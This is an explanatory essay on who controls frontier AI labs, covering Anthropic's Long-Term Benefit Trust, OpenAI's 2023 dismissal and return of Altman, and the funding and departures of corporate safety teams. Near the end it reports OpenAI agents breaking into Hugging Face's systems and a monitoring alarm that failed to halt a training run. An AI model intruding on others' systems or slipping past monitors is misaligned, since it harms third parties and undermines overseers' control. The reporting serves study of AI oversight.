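Anthropic added its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors with the right incentives when its decisions would have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which earns no money but lets it elect and remove directors. Unlike most trusts, which benefit particular people, it exists to serve a purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The five trustees serve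 one-year terms, choose their successors and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

The trust's power to appoint directors grew in steps, from one of five at first to four of seven now. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic also has to warn the trustees before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong user's reading of the company's certificate of incorporation, lists transferring a sufficiently capable model as one of them.

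Anthropic's seven co-founders also have a special share, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October ahead of its stock-market listing. They jointly own a company that holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute it, and a founder could give away 98% of their Anthropic stock and still have a say in how to vote the share, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's.

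The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to their company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. That would make it hard for investors to replace all the directors at once.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but others may be able to override or dissolve the trust. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. As of early October, loops could find no such mechanism in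 the certificate and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was still private.

The listing seems to have shifted this power toward the founders and staff. Anthropic has created another class of stock, Class E, which lets employees vote on a few specified matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

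Suppose that the trustees want to stop a release and the founders and most of the staff don't. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they can't give the order themselves. They would have to persuade or replace their four directors, who would then have to outvote the other three. They would have that majority only if the trust filled all its seats. In early October one of the four was empty, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Even if the trustees won the board vote, the founders and employees could still join forces against them. So if Mowshowitz is right, people at Anthropic who want to wait can't count on the trust when the founders and most of the staff disagree with them.

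The structure works much better if the founders want to wait. Public shareholders can't outvote them, and neither can Amazon or Google, whose shares mostly have no votes. The founders could maintain a pause even if the share price collapsed, though they might not be able to if the staff left. DeepMind's founders never had comparable protection. But this arrangement relies on the judgment of seven people who still run the company and whom the trust is supposed to check.

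Critics also doubt that the trustees would try. The founders helped select the first ones, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None is mainly an AI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Still, a former central banker may be more used to making unpopular decisions than a researcher. There is no public record of the trust opposing management on a model, so outsiders can't tell which view is right.

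### When guardians overrule owners

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter know of only three companies that have let guardians of a mission override investors. The third is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and in 2021 the directors announced they wouldn't renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, which the directors had tried to prevent.

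Fried believes that OpenAI's directors did similar damage to their own cause in 2023. He therefore approves of letting investors dismiss Anthropic's trust, because he thinks guardians who can lose their positions won't go too far. The investors' power is a serious weakness for the waiting side, since they would probably be most eager to punish the trust for stopping a valuable model.

The comparison with ice cream is limited, because Unilever could fully reverse the directors' decision a year later. If a safety committee delays a dangerous model by three months and then loses its powers, the delay can't be undone, and researchers or a government may have used the time. But guardians would have to accept that they might be able to use their power only once. Sutskever had been one of OpenAI's guardians, and according to Gioino, he founded SSI without any.

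## The OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive in 2023

On November 16, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Altman. Five days later they agreed to take him back. Much of the detailed evidence again comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which OpenAI's lawyers had a reason to make the directors look careless. Sutskever, who signed the document and then changed sides, still owned OpenAI shares when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

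### How a majority formed against Altman

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, who works for Musk's company Neuralink, left during the year. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). OpenAI (2023) noted in its statement announcing the dismissal that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

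The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. This required five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six. Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", so the timing seems to have depended heavily on who had left. If one of the four had refused, the board would have split three to three and the removal would have failed.

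### Sutskever's memo

After Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns, they asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his October 2025 testimony, the memo's first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He didn't show Altman the memo because he believed Altman would "find a way to make" the discussions with the directors "disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

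Most or perhaps all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had checked very little of what she told him. He wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, whom Sutskever never asked. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He didn't ask Brockman about it and said that doing so hadn't occurred to him. In the memo, he suggested colleagues the directors might want to interview, but he never discussed with the directors whether to interview them.

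One of the complaints went back to the quarrel that led to Anthropic's founding. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever sided with Brockman and thought Altman should have refused outright.

Sutskever told the lawyers that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. Relying on second-hand knowledge was a serious weakness in the case he gave the board, but it doesn't make the memo false. He said he hadn't since learned facts that changed his view, and Murati later gave some of the same evidence herself under oath.

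### What the other witnesses said about candour

Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior", not a single event, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Her best-known example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she discovered from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She had already told this story in a podcast interview, where she also said that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board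 member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

Zilis, who was still a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She is the mother of four of Musk's children, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's.

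When McCauley joined in 2018, she was cautiously optimistic that the nonprofit could resist pressure from investors, but she said this depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023 the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, Local News Matters reported from her deposition. She also said that others in the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

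Some of Amodei's colleagues had made a similar complaint years earlier. After the 2019 deal with Microsoft, they thought Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

Murati's most specific evidence concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need this review. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Peters (2026) reported the exchange in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same episode, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo.

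The allegation that Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion is serious but fairly narrow. It is different from releasing a model unchecked, which Musk's lawyer claimed Altman had done. David Schizer, an expert witness whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said that no board could accept such a release even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that the claim was true. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

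Altman told the court that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury never had to decide whether that was true.

### The dispute over "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner had co-written about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. It focuses on costly signals, which are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down. For example, a company might publicly promise to test its models, or spend heavily on testing before anyone requires it.

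One of the paper's case studies was about companies releasing language models. Researchers had liked OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's risks, but the paper judged it less successful as a sign of the company's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The paper judged Anthropic more favourably. It also partly defended Altman over ChatGPT, because OpenAI had intended it as a low-key research preview and it ran on a model that other customers were already using widely.

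Sutskever thought Toner's paper was a strange thing for an OpenAI director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed her future on the board with Altman and at least once supported removing her, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

The argument over the paper also became evidence about Altman's candour. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner gone, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The argument may also have made the directors hurry. Without Toner, Altman's opponents would still have had a majority, with three votes out of five, but if a friend of Altman's had replaced her, the board would have been tied three to three.

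### Whether this was a split over speed

The board said in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors and that they no longer had confidence in him. It didn't mention slowing down or delaying any model, and it promoted Murati, who was in charge of products as well as research and safety. In December, Toner said that the decision was about trust and not AI safety, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI in the last days of the crisis, also denied that a dispute over safety had caused the firing.

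Murati complained about speed, but mainly as a management problem. In September 2022 she wrote that OpenAI's approach was to "do-everything and do it fast", and that constantly changing priorities caused chaos. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

The directors' complaint about candour had a lot to do with their ability to slow things down. Several of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews, and McCauley testified that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs. A director who can't find out whether a model has passed its review can't sensibly decide whether to hold it back, whatever the bylaws allow. During the crisis Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". They seem to have been deciding whom to trust with later and more dangerous choices. The firing was therefore partly about safety, though it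 wasn't an attempt by the waiting side to stop a particular system.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, November 17, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. The board predicted a "seamless transition" in its announcement, but it had given Microsoft almost no notice and hadn't consulted OpenAI's largest investors, according to Fortune (2023). The board had also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

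Altman and his friends immediately began working on his return, while the directors said very little. McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". In a second statement on Sunday, the board said that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented it from supervising the company properly. This explained why candour mattered, but staff still had little basis for judging whether the accusation was true.

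By then the board was also losing Murati's support. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. As interim chief executive, she tried to rehire him. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the 78 text messages she and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked how the talks were going, she answered, "Sam this is very bad". The board then replaced her with Shear, whom she described to Altman as "rando twitch guy".

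According to Toner, Murati wouldn't remain as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that Murati's own support would have made the decision look legitimate.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire every OpenAI employee. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Published counts of the signatures range from 738 to more than 750, with about 745 out of 770 the usual figure. Murati was the first to sign.

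Sutskever signed too. He testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal, and that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing a tender offer that would let them sell their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

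Under the deal of November 21, Altman returned as chief executive and accepted an investigation, but neither he nor Brockman immediately regained a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. In a November 29 message to staff, which OpenAI published, Altman said the company hadn't lost a single employee or customer.

### Destroying the company, or giving it to Anthropic

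At one meeting that week, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and that she said so even more directly than he was putting it. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he "definitely" didn't think she was right at that point.

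The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, so Toner's remark was less reckless than it would have been if their job were to look after a business. OpenAI had anticipated in its charter that it might have to stop competing and help a safer rival. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by warning that she could be breaching her duties if OpenAI collapsed. She didn't accept that the board had to preserve the company in all circumstances. Even if she was right about the board's duty, closing OpenAI might not have prevented much, because the same researchers were ready to build the same kind of models at Microsoft.

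The directors also considered a merger in which a rival, Anthropic, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the proposal came on Saturday or Sunday. He testified that he was very unhappy about it, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He joined a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei, among others, were excited about the idea but raised practical problems. He didn't know what those problems were, and the talks ended very quickly.

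Toner publicly disputed this. Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying that she "wasn't the one who made" the call with Anthropic happen, and that she disagreed with Sutskever's memory of the other directors' views. They may disagree less about the call than it seems, because Sutskever had said he didn't know whether Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her. They do contradict each other about the directors' views, and Sutskever was recalling a brief conversation from two years before.

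OpenAI's lawyer suggested in the deposition that Toner had a conflict of interest. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. These connections would have given Toner good reason to be careful about a merger, but they are weak evidence that she fired Altman to help Anthropic.

### The WilmerHale review and the new board

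Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, chaired the new board, whose other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but had moved quickly, without warning important people, "without a full inquiry" and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The November 17 announcement had called this process a "deliberative review". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024),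 Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith but hadn't foreseen some of the instability that followed.

The review also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This did not clear him, although people sometimes say it did. A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal, and the published summary doesn't say whether he misled the directors. WilmerHale did find that the directors' original statement accurately described their reasons. Because OpenAI released only a summary, outsiders can't see how the lawyers judged the individual accusations. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

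Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. Altman was right in November 2023 that OpenAI had lost no employees in the crisis, but the two executives whose complaints started it left within about a year. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Murati left late that year and founded Thinking Machines Lab. Campbell left around the same time as Murati, when OpenAI was closing her team.

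### Why the dismissal failed

Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors lacked board experience. They could have interviewed more people and confirmed Murati's support before making her interim chief executive. But the majority needed all four of its members, and a slower process would have given Altman more time to win one of them over or find Toner's replacement. The directors had to keep their plan secret to get the vote, which left them with few allies afterward.

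The board's weak public explanation probably did more damage. Altman's supporters were calling colleagues and posting online while the board offered one sentence about candour. Most employees could not have known that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the evidence, and Toner complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her own team. A few documented examples on the first day might have divided the staff. Toner didn't give her fuller public account until the following May, and jurors saw the evidence two years after that.

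Money must have mattered to some of those who signed the letter. The tender offer was close, and employees with valuable shares had an obvious reason to want the old management back. But it's impossible to tell from the signatures how many signed for that reason. Some probably signed because they admired Altman, and others because nearly everyone around them had signed. Sutskever testified that he hadn't been concerned about losing his own equity, though his lawyer wouldn't let him say what it was worth.

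The two best-documented signatures on the employee letter calling for Altman's return are poor evidence of loyalty to him. Murati and Sutskever both thought he had been dishonest, but signed because they believed the company would otherwise collapse. Murati said again in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Once enough people expected the rest to leave, even Altman's critics had a reason to want him back.

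Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made it reasonable to believe that they would carry out their threat to resign. Employees who resign together usually have to find separate jobs and lose their equipment and colleagues. Microsoft could hire the whole group at once, had the computers they needed, and already had rights to OpenAI's technology short of AGI. Because Microsoft could do this without a vote on OpenAI's board, its offer is the best argument that OpenAI's governance structure couldn't work against the company's main funder, although a united staff might have forced the board to give way even without Microsoft.

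The directors never lost their legal power. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could have refused to resign. They would have kept control of a nonprofit whose company had almost no staff left, while Altman and most of the company's researchers continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have dismissed him.

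## Safety teams inside the companies: promises, budgets and departures

In July 2023, four months before he voted to dismiss Altman, Sutskever became joint leader of a new OpenAI research team called Superalignment with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI would keep building more capable models, and the team would try to work out how to control them before they became much smarter than people.

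Other AI companies have made similar deals with staff who worry about the technology. The company keeps building, and the staff who want to wait get a team, a budget and early access to the models. This can benefit researchers, since hardly any of them could afford to train a frontier model elsewhere. It also helps the company recruit cautious people, and some of the methods its safety researchers invent make its products easier to sell.

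A safety team usually controls its own research. It may also test a model before release, write a public report on the dangers and advise the executives. But it usually has no veto and no say over the release date, and it has to ask somebody else for compute. The executives can therefore weaken it by repeatedly turning down its requests for compute, without abolishing it or changing its purpose.

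### What OpenAI promised

Sutskever and Leike set out the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Existing methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people won't be able to judge a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, and use vast amounts of compute to multiply its work. Before anyone could trust this researcher, the team would need three things:

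- AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone.
- Automated searches for bad behavior and for worrying patterns inside a model.
- Deliberately misaligned models, to check that these methods catch the worst problems.

The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

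The promise was vague. "To date" fixed the amount as of July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company acquired more chips. OpenAI didn't define "secured", which could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. It also dedicated the compute to solving a problem to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so the Superalignment team couldn't necessarily claim all of it.

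Even the yearly amount was unclear. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total doubled every year after that:

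| Reading of the promise | Units in each of the four years | Share of all compute in year 1 | Share of all compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 2% | 1.75% |

If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute at the end, it could have given the team very little until mid-2026 without breaking its pledge. By the standard of Toner's paper on costly signals, this made the pledge weak evidence of commitment, because a company risks little by making a promise that outsiders can't check.

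### What the team received and published

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received much less in the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between revisions, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions.

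Five of these people said the shortage worsened after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to win it more chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If that person is right, the crisis can't be the main explanation. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

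*The New Yorker* later reported that the team's share was about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The two accounts agree, but they may rely on some of the same people. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let anyone check them.

The team did publish research. In its best-known paper, from December 2023, a weak model stood in for a human supervisor and a strong model stood in for superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong. They then measured how much of GPT-4's ability survived this poor teaching:

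share of the gap recovered = (GPT-4's score − supervisor's score) / (GPT-4's score after training on correct answers − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and GPT-4 would score 90% after training on correct answers. If GPT-4 scores 80% after training on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered 20 of a possible 30 points, or two-thirds. In the experiments, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks once the researchers reinforced its own confident answers during training. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train chatbots. A weak model's mistakes may also differ from a person's, so a method that works in this experiment might fail with human supervisors.

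One of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. That is plausible, since the team's plan depended on running automated researchers at enormous scale, but nobody can tell what those ideas would have achieved.

### The resignations of May 2024

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. On May 15 Leike posted only the words "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

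Leike complained that OpenAI wasn't preparing for later, more capable models, but he didn't name any model that it should have held back. Altman and Brockman thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes. According to Kahn, though, they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. This was different from the safety work Leike thought OpenAI was neglecting.

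OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment research. Some work continued to appear, including a method OpenAI published in June for finding recognizable concepts inside GPT-4. Leo Gao, formerly of EleutherAI, had developed the method with Sutskever, Leike and others.

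Sutskever went on to found SSI. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to "continue the superalignment mission". His new team would study AI-assisted supervision, strong models that learn from weak ones, and automated alignment research, so the research programme largely continued at a competitor.

### Counting the departures

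That August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left during 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of roughly 30 remained. Besides Sutskever and Leike, those who left included Schulman and Collin Burns, the lead author of the December 2023 paper. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company focused on products.

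The departures Kokotajlo could name make a large loss of AGI safety staff believable, but the proportion who left is less certain. He had worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 and still had friends there, so he was in a good position to count, but he had also quit that April after losing trust in its leaders. He didn't precisely define who counted as AGI safety staff, and in a group of 30, including or excluding a few people changes the proportion noticeably. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when it closed, and other teams did related work.

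Kokotajlo acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Schulman, who also went to Anthropic, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. After Superalignment ended, some of its members who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

The estimate would be more informative alongside the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, because AI companies were competing fiercely for staff and half of a small specialist group might leave for ordinary reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's newer employees often came from product, sales and marketing, while many earlier ones had come from AI research or safety. This hiring would have reduced the safety researchers' share of the staff even if none had resigned.

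OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but didn't offer a different count.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, as its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Rosie Campbell, who later testified about the board's lack of safety experience, had worked on the team. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, interpreted the closure as part of a shift away from OpenAI's original mission.

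Brundage gave milder reasons for leaving. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he thought he could do more from outside. But he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it supported his decision to pursue policy research outside the industry, and it moved the team's members to other groups.

Despite its name, the Mission Alignment team mainly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. It also helped keep internal practices consistent with that mission, according to Data Phoenix. Altman announced the team on September 25, 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI closed it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". The article's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.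 OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization. Because the team had only seven people, who mostly didn't do technical safety research, its closure is much weaker evidence of neglect than the end of Superalignment.

Other safety groups survived but kept changing leaders. Aleksander Mądry was the first head of Preparedness, which assesses whether models could help cause catastrophes. OpenAI reassigned him, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems, and Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist. Achiam also left, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. A new leader has to learn whom to persuade before arguing for a delay, so frequent changes can weaken a team even when its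 budget is intact.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost someone who worked on safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public warning about global risks, according to Memorandum.

### Robinson's case for running laboratories like nuclear plants

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after overseeing the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He had also helped draft the company's safety framework, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He explained his decision in *The Atlantic* on October 3, days after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

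Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported that his examples included OpenAI agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

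A later failure involved a model in training. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, a monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the run, and someone shut it down by hand two and a half hours later.

Robinson wanted frontier laboratories to work "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. In three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026).

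Hiring such people could help with the two-and-a-half-hour delay, because engineers in other industries know how to design an automatic shutdown and rehearse an emergency. The comparison with those industries works less well for alignment, because engineers understand the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands why a large model behaves as it does. Robinson seems to have recognized this. He also wanted developers, before building significantly stronger systems, to create a new science that could ensure models choose safely when nobody is watching. That would be a much bigger change than hiring safety engineers, since it might halt frontier development for years.

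Reactors and airlines also have regulators who can shut them down. An internal safety team modeled on the ones in those industries would still lack that power. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives had to come "from outside the company". He wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes, but said he and his colleagues had been so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider any.

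OpenAI answered that it does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had shelved a model that week after the model failed safety tests, which is some evidence for the claim. OpenAI also said it was improving the security of its testing environments, using more outside evaluators and trying to detect worrying behavior earlier in training.

Robinson said that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This is partly because the company grew fast, but his remark is another reason to compare departures from the safety teams with those from the rest of the company.

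### Google's and Microsoft's earlier disputes

Companies had made similar bargains over less dramatic dangers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI group, which studied problems such as prejudice in AI systems. In late 2020 Gebru co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", which warned that large language models absorb bigotry from their training data, use a lot of energy and produce fluent text that people may mistake for understanding.

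Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, her senior manager, said the paper had ignored relevant research on reducing the harms it described. Gebru asked Google to explain the review and make other changes, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, but she said Google had fired her.

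In February 2021 Google placed the group in a larger responsible-AI organization under another executive, Marian Croak. The next day it dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential files outside the company. That May, soon after losing the people most willing to challenge it, Google said it would double its AI ethics research staff to about 200.

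Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 moved most of its members into product teams and left about seven. In a recording that journalists obtained, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in a much larger round of layoffs.

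Microsoft pointed out that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which wrote company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams. Fourteen months later, OpenAI defended closing its Superalignment team in a similar way.

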